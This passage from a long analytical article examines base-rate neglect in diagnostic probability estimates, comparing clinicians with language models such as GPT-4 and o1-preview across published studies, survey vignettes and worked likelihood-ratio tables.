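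A third explanation is that the format of the question causes the errors. With percentages, the solver has to multiply each accuracy figure by the size of the group it applies to. With natural frequencies, the counts of people introduced earlier, that multiplication is already done. If 8 women with cancer and 99 without it test positive, those counts reflect the base rate.

Rewording the question this way does help. When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard puzzle as a story about 1,000 Americans, 56% of their participants solved it, as *Base rate neglect in computer science education* reports. Whiting and colleagues describe a randomised trial that varied both the numbers and whether a picture accompanied them:

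| | No picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 23% correct | 68% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 48% correct | 73% correct |

Counts doubled the success rate when there was no picture, but adding a picture to the percentages helped even more. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues similarly found that a tree diagram with counts raised the share of correct answers from 12% to 35%, while a graph for converting pretest into posttest probabilities, which used no counts, raised it to 40%.

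Their tree also shows where many doctors go wrong. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 had the disease, and 300 of those tested positive. Fifty healthy patients also tested positive, so the probability of disease after a positive test is 300 out of 350. Of the doctors given the tree, 84% correctly identified the 300, but only 35% gave the right probability. Most of those who got the probability wrong had found the 300 but did not divide by everyone who tested positive, which again suggests confusion about which group to divide by.

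Training adds to the effect of the format. After a one-hour class on turning percentages into counts, the medical students studied by Feufel and colleagues improved from 36% to 64% on a problem stated in percentages, and from 68% to 89% on one stated in counts. One problem was about men in a choir and the other about poisonous mushrooms, so part of the gap between formats may reflect which problem was easier.

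Counts are also harder to use when a patient has several tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) calls counts the gold standard for a single test but suggests that odds and likelihood ratios might work better for a sequence of tests.

### How often doctors face this puzzle

One objection to the Harvard puzzle is that doctors seldom meet a problem like it. In the puzzle, doctors are given a prevalence and a false-positive rate and told to assume that they know nothing about the person's symptoms or signs. In practice, a doctor usually knows a good deal about a patient's symptoms and signs but isn't given those numbers.

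Doctors' accounts of their own work support the objection. In one survey in Whiting and colleagues' review, 82% of doctors said they used sensitivity and specificity, but only 58% used them to interpret results, and fewer than 1% used likelihood ratios. Doctors who fail the puzzle may still judge their own patients reasonably well, for instance by remembering how often patients with a positive test were ill.

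The objection is weaker for screening, where most people have no symptoms and the disease is usually rare. WGBH's *Doctors muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) describes an investigation into prenatal tests in the United States, which found that the four main companies exaggerated the tests' accuracy and that some women, poorly advised by their doctors, had ended pregnancies with healthy fetuses after false positives. A doctor who thinks a positive screening result makes disease nearly certain is making the same error with a real patient that people make in the puzzle.

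### GPT-4 on ten biases

Language models could solve the puzzle by 2023. When Valetopoulou and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT-3.5, the model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer. Only 10 of their 60 clinicians and students had done so unaided.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, looked at base-rate neglect alongside nine other biases. They wrote ten vignettes, each in two versions that should not lead a rational doctor astray, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models answered as 500 invented clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 showed bias on nine of the ten vignettes. These are its results on four of them:

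| Difference between the versions | What the researchers counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Lung surgery described by survival or by deaths | Recommending surgery | 75% and 12% |
| Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | Listing a lung clot as a possible diagnosis | 100% and 26% |
| Patient later died or recovered | Calling the same treatment inappropriate | 85% and 0% |
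| High or low prevalence of a virus | Correcting for false positives | 94% and 93% |

GPT-4 showed almost no base-rate neglect on the last vignette, but the order of information still affected which diagnoses it considered. It was far more likely to consider a lung clot when a symptom was moved to the start of a case, although the patient was the same.

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) compares the surgery result with earlier studies of physicians. Physicians' recommendations shifted by 34 percentage points between the two descriptions, while GPT-4's shifted by 63. GPT-4 appeared to amplify the human bias, but Gemini showed no such effect on the same vignette. In another vignette, about giving in to pressure, Gemini was less likely to order a test when someone requested it, the reverse of the usual human bias. Both models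 learned from huge amounts of human writing, so the writing alone probably doesn't explain why only GPT-4 shared the physicians' bias.

The study's 500 clinicians were 500 prompts to the same model, and changing their characteristics made little difference to the answers, so the study is less broad than it looks. It also measured each bias with a single vignette, and another case might have given a larger or smaller effect.

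A year later, in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025), the same researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases in mind. The answers became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. This suggests that a model's discussion of a bias is poor evidence that it has avoided it.

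### Remembering the answer or knowing the method

The Harvard and mammogram puzzles appear in textbooks and research papers, usually with the solution, so a model could answer them correctly from memory. Models sometimes do this. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and on 149 variants altered so that the familiar solution no longer worked. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the original puzzle's answer.

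Accuracy can drop similarly when medical questions are altered. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes an experiment that replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by over 25% for GPT-4o and by 9 to 16% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Neither experiment tested base rates, and all these models have successors.

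An early test of the mammogram puzzle also hints that models rely on memory. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found that GPT-4 solved it with Bayes' theorem, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved it in March 2023 but failed in August. When they removed all the numbers but still asked for a percentage, Google's Bard answered 80%, the sensitivity in the original puzzle. Bard must have taken that figure from the earlier question or from its training text. Talboy and Fuller count this as a human-like error, although a question without numbers has no single correct answer.

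Wang and Redelmeier's vignette is better evidence because it came in two versions with different prevalences. According to Petrova, GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly in both. If so, it was not repeating one memorised figure, which could not be right at both prevalences. This conclusion is less secure if "correcting for false positives" only required GPT-4 to allow for them, because a stock warning about false positives would then have counted as correct.

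GPT-4 may have learned how to solve the base-rate puzzle from published solutions, as a student would. That still counts as a correction, because the model does better than clinicians on a problem they reliably get wrong. The result is also consistent with the model having learned the explanation of the error more strongly than the error itself. Doctors' wrong answers to the puzzle mostly appear in articles that also give the right one.

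Later models probably do better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten classic psychology questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Some of this improvement may again be due to memory, because all ten questions came from published research. On questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, more advanced models answered more like people and less rationally. This could explain why GPT-4 handled base rates well but was swayed by how surgery was described. It doesn't explain the lung clot result, which concerns a belief.

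### New numbers and unfamiliar stories

Problems that the model cannot have seen are a more demanding test. For *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) wrote 50 new multiple-choice questions and took another 50 from a published book. In February 2026 they gave both sets, in English and Turkish, to five models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models answered 97.0% of the new questions correctly and 98.4% of the published ones, so memorised questions can explain very little of their success.

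The new question they missed most often required Bayes' rule. It concerned a woman whose mother carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The woman had a 1 in 2 chance of being a carrier, but she had three healthy sons. A carrier has a 1 in 8 chance of having three healthy sons, while a non-carrier can expect all her sons to be healthy. The odds that she is a carrier therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:8, which is a probability of 1 in 9, or about 11%.

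Five models answered the question in two languages. Five of the ten answers were wrong, and all five were the same wrong option. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues suggest that the models may share a misleading shortcut or have learned from overlapping text. Bad wording in the question could also have led them to the same option. No clinicians answered the question, so the study cannot show whether they would have made the same mistake.

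The other question with five wrong answers asked for the smallest human chromosome, which is 21. All five wrong answers were 22, which older teaching gave as the smallest. Training text is a more likely cause here, so the error is plausibly inherited, but it doesn't involve probability.

Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, put a Bayesian problem in a children's story. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time the card is next to the cat. The cat says the card is not next to it. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 occasions, the cat would deny that the card was next to it on 18 when it was and on 9 when it was not. The card is therefore probably next to the cat, but someone who ignored the 90% would conclude the opposite.

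Different reasoning models sometimes reached opposite answers to this problem. They used counts of cases only when Araya told them to, and then inconsistently. However, a wrong answer could have come from a mistake about distance rather than from base-rate neglect. The prompt also listed coordinates for a barn, a sheep, a cow and other objects, and the models had to use these to work out which book was nearest the cat.

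A model can also supply the numbers itself. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated how often male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. After learning about the surgery, both models gave probabilities close to those calculated with Bayes' rule from their other estimates.

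The models' answers are weak evidence that they used the base rate well. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. Anyone who has performed surgery must then be the doctor, whatever the base rate, so a model that ignored the base rate would have given the same answer. Claude's answers also depended on question order. It was 100% certain that the person was the doctor in all 210 trials where it first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when it gave those estimates last. That 95% contradicts its later estimate of zero for nurses.

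When a question leaves out the base rate, the right figure also depends on the source of the case. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) point out in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* that diagnoses have different prior probabilities in radiology quizzes than in ordinary practice, and that earlier researchers had not told models when a case came from a quiz.

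## Estimating probability from a patient's story, before and after a test

Unlike people solving the Harvard puzzle, a doctor with a real patient has to supply the base rate and the test's accuracy from memory. So does a language model given only a patient's story.

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 US practitioners to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. Other researchers later put the same five questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1-preview. Together, the results are the closest available to a like-for-like comparison of clinicians' and models' probability estimates.

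### Five questions for practitioners and models

Four of the questions describe a patient in primary care:

- A previously healthy 35-year-old woman who smokes has had five days of tiredness, productive cough and worsening breathlessness. Her temperature is 38.9°C, her heart rate is 105, and her breath sounds are faint low on the right side. Does she have pneumonia? The test is a chest X-ray.
- A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors comes for her annual visit. Does she have breast cancer? The test is a mammogram.
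- A 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors. Does she have cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle? The test is an exercise stress test.
- A 65-year-old man being seen for osteoarthritis says that his urine smells foul. Urinating causes him no pain or difficulty, and a dipstick finds a trace of blood. Does he have a urinary tract infection? The test is a urine culture.

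For each patient, practitioners estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The fifth question was the 1-in-1,000 puzzle, with all its numbers supplied.

Morgan and colleagues looked up the correct answers after finalising the survey. They took the pretest probability, sensitivity and specificity from recent systematic reviews where they could. If the reviews were old, they added important newer studies, and if there were no reviews, they averaged studies that guidelines often cite. A panel of physicians then agreed on a reference range for each answer. Bayes' rule connects the pretest and post-test ranges. For pneumonia, the pretest range is 25 to 42% and a positive X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 2.57, so the range after a positive X-ray is 46 to 65%.

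The practitioners answered on paper between June 2018 and November 2019, without reference works. They included 290 residents (doctors still in specialist training), 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

For *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question 100 times in October 2023, with a prompt that made it commit to a number. Brodeur and colleagues did the same with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They later published the experiment in the journal Science, as part of Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. These are the median answers:

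| Question | Reference range | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| After a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| After a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer, before the mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| After a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| After a negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
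| Cardiac ischaemia, before the stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After a positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 68.7% | 10.9% |
| After a negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Urinary infection, before the culture | 0–1% | 20% | 25.6% | 15% |
| After a positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| After a negative culture | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Puzzle, after a positive test | 2% | 95% | 2% | – |
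| Puzzle, after a negative test | 0% | 5% | 0% | – |

The practitioners' median was above the reference range in all 14 rows. Seniority made little difference. Attending physicians were closer to the range than residents on breast cancer before the mammogram (2% against 5%) but further from it on pneumonia before the X-ray (85% against 80%). GPT-4's median was in range in 4 of the 14 rows. The preprint gives no o1-preview figures for the puzzle, but in the other 12 rows o1-preview's median was in range 3 times and narrowly missed it after a positive mammogram.

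### A wrong start or a wrong adjustment

Someone who gives too high a probability after a test may have started with too high an estimate, given the result too much weight, or both. The implied likelihood ratio distinguishes these two errors. Morgan and colleagues calculated it for each practitioner and reported the median.

Nobody has published the same figures for the models, but the medians in the table above give an approximation. GPT-4's median estimate rose from 2.5% to 68.7% after a positive stress test. In odds, that is a rise from 0.0256 to 2.19, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 86. The median for o1-preview rose from 5% to 10.9%, which implies a ratio of about 2.3.

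| Result | Published evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 (approx.) | o1-preview (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Negative chest X-ray | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Positive mammogram | 13–33 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Negative mammogram | 0.05–0.24 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Positive stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Negative stress test | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
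| Positive urine culture | 9 | 9.0 | 26 | 51 |
| Negative urine culture | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The approximation is rough. Working from the practitioners' medians gives the right ratio for a positive X-ray and a positive stress test, but 19 instead of 44 for a positive mammogram and 16 instead of 9 for a positive culture. A twofold difference between columns may therefore come from the method alone, but the gap between 86 and 2.3 is far too large for that.

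Practitioners' mistakes on mammography and on the stress test differ. A practitioner who starts with a 5% probability of breast cancer and gives a positive mammogram its correct weight arrives at 41 to 63%. The wrong starting probability is therefore enough to explain the practitioners' answer of 50%. If they had started from the correct 0.25%, even their inflated likelihood ratio of 44 would have led to only 10%.

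Practitioners put the probability at 70% after the stress test, and more of their error came from how they adjusted for the result than from their starting estimate. Starting from their estimate of 10% and adjusting correctly gives about 20%, while starting from the correct 2.7% and adjusting as they did gives about 37%.

Practitioners gave too little weight to a negative mammogram. The median implied likelihood ratio was 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not change the probability estimate after a negative result.

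### Family physicians in Istanbul

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the questions for Turkey and interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul between November 2021 and March 2022. The six scenarios covered three cancer screenings, pneumonia, urinary infection and COVID-19. The physicians' median estimates were too high in every scenario, both before and after testing. On the 1-in-1,000 puzzle, they gave the common wrong answer of 95%.

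The cancer scenarios again suggest that the error comes from the starting probability. The last two columns below are likelihood ratios calculated from the medians, and the same caution applies as before.

| Cancer | Before the test: physicians (reference) | After a positive test: physicians (reference) | Implied ratio: physicians | Implied ratio: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 9 | 13–32 |
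| Cervical | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 19 | 14 |
| Colorectal | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 13 | 12 |

The physicians' starting probability for cervical cancer was 500 times too high, but they gave a positive smear about the right weight. Their median estimates for all three cancers did not change after a negative result, and neither did US practitioners' median estimate for breast cancer.

Some of the Istanbul reference figures are hard to believe. The reference probability of COVID-19 falls from about 50% to 0.04% after a negative PCR test, which would require a test that misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 infected people. For pneumonia, a positive X-ray raises the reference probability only from 5% to 6.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, whereas Morgan and colleagues used 2.6 for the same test. The size of the physicians' error in these two scenarios is therefore uncertain. For cancer screening,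 no reasonable change to the reference would bring it in line with the physicians' estimates.

### Mammography, where the models correct clinicians

GPT-4 and o1-preview both did much better than practitioners on breast cancer. Practitioners' pretest estimate was about 20 times too high, GPT-4's was about five times too high, and o1-preview's was in the reference range. Both models gave high estimates for pneumonia, so a habit of giving low numbers does not explain their better results on breast cancer.

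Breast cancer screening may be an unusually easy case for a model because its statistics appear in so much text. It is also the subject of the mammogram puzzle, whose most familiar version has a false-positive rate of 9.6% and an answer of 7.8%. GPT-4's median estimate after a positive mammogram was exactly 7.8%, and roughly a quarter or more of its 100 answers were that number.

GPT-4 may have recalled the puzzle's answer. That would explain why its answer of 7.8% does not fit its starting estimate of 1.4%, which the puzzle's test would raise to 10.6%. In that case, GPT-4's answer was good partly by luck. The estimates from o1-preview, 0.3% before the test and 2.8% after, are better evidence of a real correction because they match the published statistics rather than the puzzle.

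### The stress test, where the error disappeared

GPT-4 and practitioners gave almost identical probabilities after a positive stress test, 68.7% and 70%, but they reached them differently. Practitioners started too high and then overweighted the result. GPT-4 started with an accurate estimate but overweighted the result about four times as much as practitioners did. If it had weighted the result correctly, it would have answered 5 or 6%. The similarity of the final answers is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the error from clinicians.

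GPT-4's median estimate was also higher after a negative stress test (5%) than before any test (2.5%). The two sets of answers overlapped considerably, so the difference may be noise, but it hardly suggests careful calculation. Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4 formally worked through only the 1-in-1,000 puzzle. On the patient vignettes, its answers seemed to vary because of randomness in how it generates text.

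A year later o1-preview answered 10.9%, just inside the reference range. Brodeur and colleagues single this out as the case where it substantially outperformed both GPT-4 and clinicians. The figure looks calculated, because Bayes' rule gives 10.9% for a 5% pretest probability and a test with 70% sensitivity and specificity. Those are realistic figures for a stress test.

o1-preview most likely did better than GPT-4 because it reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4 may also have encountered the stress test's accuracy in training but failed to use it. Asking GPT-4 to write down the sensitivity and specificity first would have tested this, but Rodman and colleagues used one simple prompt throughout. The two models may also have been trained on different text.

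The error's absence in o1-preview does not show where GPT-4's error came from. If GPT-4 learned from clinicians' writing that a positive stress test means heart disease, o1-preview may have learned the same association and overridden it by calculating. An error that a model avoids by reasoning could still return when the model answers quickly.

Correcting this error matters for patients, because 78% of the practitioners said they would treat for ischaemia after the positive test, when the probability of disease was at most 11%.

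### Pneumonia, where the error persisted

For pneumonia, o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4. GPT-4 estimated the pretest probability at 72%, o1-preview at 70% and practitioners at 80%, compared with a reference range of 25 to 42%. After a positive X-ray, all three median estimates were about 95%.

Here too, o1-preview seems to have calculated its answer. A 70% pretest probability and an X-ray with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity give 94.9%, which is exactly the model's median estimate. If so, it did the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong inputs. Reasoning at length helps a model combine its figures, but it cannot correct a bad starting estimate unless the model also questions that estimate.

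After a negative X-ray, the models' estimates came closer to the reference because two errors partly cancelled out. The models had overestimated the probability of disease before the test, and they then overestimated how much a negative result should lower it. Starting from 70%, a negative X-ray with the published likelihood ratio should lower the probability to about 44%. The lower answer from o1-preview, 28.5%, amounts to dividing the odds by about six, when the evidence supports dividing by three.

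Independent figures support the pretest range. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, uses a rule that counts five findings: fever, a fast heart rate, decreased breath sounds, crackles in the lungs and no history of asthma. A primary care patient with four of them has a 27% chance of pneumonia. The woman in the vignette has four, if "previously healthy" means that she has no asthma. *Identifying Outpatients with Acute Cough at Very Low Risk of Pneumonia*, from the same organisation, puts the chance at about 30% when the doctor's overall impression is pneumonia.

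The range after a positive X-ray is easier to dispute. The first of those articles recommends an X-ray to confirm the diagnosis, and a doctor who regards the X-ray as confirmation will say 95%. Morgan and colleagues' range of 46 to 65% assumes a much weaker test. Practitioners and models may have been following the usual medical convention of treating a positive X-ray as confirmation, which would make their agreement on 95% less of a shared error than it seems.

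That explanation doesn't apply before the X-ray, and it is reasonable to suspect that models inherited the error from clinicians. But the patient has nearly textbook pneumonia, so a model could have learned the high figure from exam questions instead of clinicians' judgement. Morgan and colleagues suggest that practitioners may make the error because they often rightly give antibiotics when infection is only moderately likely, and so come to think of the patients they treat as having the disease. In the survey, 72.5% of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. Neither explanation has been tested in a model.

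### Bacteria in the urine, presented as an infection

Many people have bacteria in their urine without being ill, a condition called asymptomatic bacteriuria. According to AHRQ, it affects 11 to 16% of women aged 70 to 90 and 25 to 50% of women in long-term care. A positive culture shows that bacteria are present, but a urinary tract infection also requires symptoms. AHRQ advises that foul-smelling urine does not indicate an infection and that doctors should not order a culture for most patients without symptoms. The man in the fourth vignette, who "has no particular preference for testing and wants your advice" (as quoted by MDedge), should not have been tested.

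After a positive culture, both models gave a 90% probability of infection, although the reference range is 0 to 8.3%. Practitioners' median was 80%, but a quarter of them answered 30% or less, so a fair number evidently recognized that infection was still unlikely. GPT-4 almost never did, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 90 to 95%. On average, practitioners missed the reference by 62 percentage points, o1-preview by 78 and GPT-4 by 88. This is the only vignette on which both models did clearly worse than people.

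The practitioners' error also extended to treatment. Baghdadi, Korenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration of Primary Care Clinician Attitudes and Cognitive Characteristics*, analysed the same survey and found that 392 of 551 clinicians said they would give this man antibiotics. Family doctors and clinicians who generally favour more medical care were more likely to say so, and residents were less likely.

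Rodman and colleagues attribute the error to the question, which asks about a urinary tract infection although the patient has bacteriuria. They think GPT-4 probably accepted the diagnosis it was offered. But GPT-4 doesn't generally accept the disease named in a question. The other vignettes also name a disease, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of breast cancer at 1.4% and of ischaemia at 2.5%.

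The name matters more here because "urinary tract infection" can also loosely mean bacteria in the urine. Under that definition, 90% after a positive culture is a sensible answer, and even o1-preview's 15% before the culture would be plausible for an older person. The models may have estimated the probabilities reasonably but used the wrong definition of the disease.

A model could have inherited that definition from clinicians. Morgan and colleagues point out that medicine came to separate asymptomatic bacteriuria from infection over time, and most practitioners in their survey still treated the two alike. A model would learn the loose meaning from older papers and from any records in which doctors gave antibiotics to patients like this one. The question's wording would then trigger the error because of what the model had learned from clinicians' writing.

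To help separate these possibilities, a researcher could ask two questions about the same patient: how likely he is to have bacteria in his urine, and how likely he is to have an infection that needs antibiotics. If a model answers 90% and then 5%, it distinguishes the two and its original error came from the term, but if it answers 90% to both, it is wrong about the patient. The researcher would need to ask practitioners the same two questions.

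Neither Rodman and colleagues nor Brodeur and colleagues tried rewording the question. On current evidence, the wording is the more likely immediate cause, mainly because the models' answers make good sense under the looser definition. Whether the models learned that definition from clinicians is unknown.

### Whether the errors follow the same pattern

The four vignettes allow a crude check of whether the models err most where clinicians do. The table shows the median pretest odds divided by the odds at the middle of the reference range, so 1 is correct.

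| Vignette | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 50 | 68 | 35 |
| Breast cancer | 21 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

GPT-4's errors fall in the same order as practitioners'. Two unrelated orderings of four items would match 1 time in 24, so this is weak evidence that the two are related. But GPT-4's figures for breast cancer and pneumonia are nearly tied, and a different reference value could swap them. The order also doesn't hold for o1-preview, where breast cancer drops from second place to last.

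o1-preview still makes large errors in two vignettes, both about infections, and in both the patient's story contains a sign that people associate with the disease. The woman having a routine mammogram has no such sign. This may be because models have learned good base rates but give too much weight to suggestive findings. Four vignettes are too few to rule out chance or a problem specific to infections.

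### What practitioners meant by their numbers

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests that practitioners raised their estimates to reflect the danger of missing a diagnosis, so they may not have been stating the probability of disease. A practitioner who thinks cancer is unlikely but would hate to miss it might write 5% to mean that the patient needs a mammogram.

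To see whether this is plausible, Nixon and colleagues assumed that practitioners privately knew the correct probabilities, and calculated how much worse than overtreatment they must have considered undertreatment:

cost ratio = odds the practitioner stated ÷ true odds of disease

The ratios were 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. They left out the bacteriuria vignette because they doubted that its survey data was accurate. Earlier research on doctors' attitudes to treating pneumonia implied a ratio of 14.7, close to their 15.8, so the explanation is at least possible.

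The implied likelihood ratios suggest that fear of missing a disease is not the full explanation. If a practitioner multiplied the odds by the same factor before and after a test because of this fear, the factor would cancel out and the implied likelihood ratio would be correct. For a positive stress test, the implied ratio was 21 when it should have been about 2.3. To explain that difference, fear of missing heart disease would have to be about nine times as strong after the test as before it. A constant factor also doesn't explain why a negative mammogram left estimates unchanged. Fear best explains the high starting probabilities, which are also the larger part of the error on mammography.

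If Nixon and colleagues are partly right, a model that learned from such practitioners to give high figures would have copied their caution rather than a mistaken belief. Its figures would still mislead anyone who used them as probabilities.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Brodeur and colleagues call the practitioners a nationally representative sample, but Morgan and colleagues recruited them through group practices and residency programmes in seven states and Washington, DC. Their median age was 32, more than half were residents, and many worked in academic hospitals. Patients there are more likely to be seriously ill, and seeing them may have raised the practitioners' estimates. Another explanation, from a letter to the journal that Nixon and colleagues cite, is the inexperience of doctors in the sample. But the attending physicians' similar answers count against this, as do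 the answers of the Istanbul physicians, who had practised for 17 years on average.

The practitioners also answered before the COVID-19 pandemic put test accuracy in the daily news, but the Istanbul survey found the same overestimates during the pandemic. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects more generally that Brodeur and colleagues compared new models with doctors from older studies. This objection matters less for the probability questions than for the other experiments, since the questions were identical and nobody had to grade the answers. allenlimd also writes that every group, including the models, overestimated uncommon conditions, but o1-preview's median estimates for breast cancer before the mammogram and after a positive one are not too high.

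A more serious problem is that the error measure behind the headline result for GPT-4 penalises a group whose members disagree. Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4 had less error than clinicians before testing and after negative results in all five cases. They measured error by averaging how far each answer was from the reference. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and three clinicians answer 1%, 20% and 80%. Their median is 20% and their average error is 33 percentage points. A model that answers 26% three times has a worse median but a smaller average error, 25 points.

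The bacteriuria vignette gave a similar result. Before the culture, GPT-4's median was further from the reference than the practitioners' median, but its average error was smaller, at 26 points against their 32. Rodman and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower spread of GPT-4's answers probably explains its lower error. GPT-4's median was still closer to the reference in six of the nine comparisons, and two were ties. The spread among practitioners matters to a patient who sees only one of them. But 100 runs of one model all come from the same source, so their agreement isn't evidence that the answer is right.

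The answers could have been in the models' training data, since Morgan and colleagues published their questions and reference ranges in 2021 and o1-preview's training text runs to October 2023. But simple recall would not produce these results, because both models got the figures for pneumonia and bacteriuria badly wrong, and the published table has the correct figures for those too.

The small number of vignettes is a harder problem. In all four, the patient probably does not have the disease before testing, so the survey could not have revealed a tendency to underestimate. The vignettes are also short and tidy. Gao and colleagues asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, a similarly worded question about 660 real hospital patients, using their vital signs and laboratory results. The percentages that the models wrote ranked patients with sepsis, heart failure or an irregular heartbeat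 above the others barely more often than chance. Those models are weaker than GPT-4 and were not given a patient's story, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers five tidy questions well will do as well with real hospital patients.

No published study appears to have repeated the survey with a model from 2025 or 2026. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 had already replaced o1-preview, and they expected the newer models to perform as well or better. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman said his group had "largely moved on" to other research, such as using models to catch doctors' errors early. Repeating the survey would take little effort, and the pneumonia and bacteriuria vignettes would be the most informative because o1-preview's reasoning did not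 correct the errors in either one.

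## How a memorable detail competes with how common a disease is

Suggestive findings may explain o1-preview's errors on pneumonia and urinary infection. Psychologists have studied how such details affect judgment since 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often judge probability by rules of thumb, which they called heuristics. Two of these heuristics are relevant to diagnosis.

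Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it matches a typical example. A patient who fits the textbook picture of a rare disease seems likely to have it, even if a common illness produces the same picture in far more people. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring these biases in language models, cites 1982 research in which people overestimated how common memorable dangers were, such as plane crashes and homicides. Doctors also have memorable examples to draw on, both from their own patients and from case reports.

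Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong diagnosis which heuristic produced it. A doctor who suspects malaria in a feverish traveller may be matching him to a typical malaria patient (representativeness) or remembering a patient who had it (availability). A language model has no patients to remember, so for models both terms can only describe a pattern of answers. A researcher can look for that pattern by adding one memorable detail to a case, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how often the answer changes.

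### One detail added to the same case

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (2026), Nadkarni, Omar and their team at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York tested how a memorable detail affects the diagnoses of clinicians and 22 language models. They wrote 100 short cases, each with a most probable diagnosis and a "lure", a plausible but less probable diagnosis that one added detail would bring to mind.

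In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days. The correct answer is an upper respiratory tract infection, such as a cold. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, which makes malaria a tempting wrong answer. Both versions offer the same four diagnoses and ask for the most probable one. In other cases, the added detail is the patient's job, an exposure or a family history.

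The 47 clinicians were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in specialist training, 8 medical students and 2 people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases, and half of the questions included the added detail. The table compares clinicians and models on those 21 cases. The frontier models are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest available when the researchers collected their data in June 2026.

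| | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with it | Correct, without the detail | Correct, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
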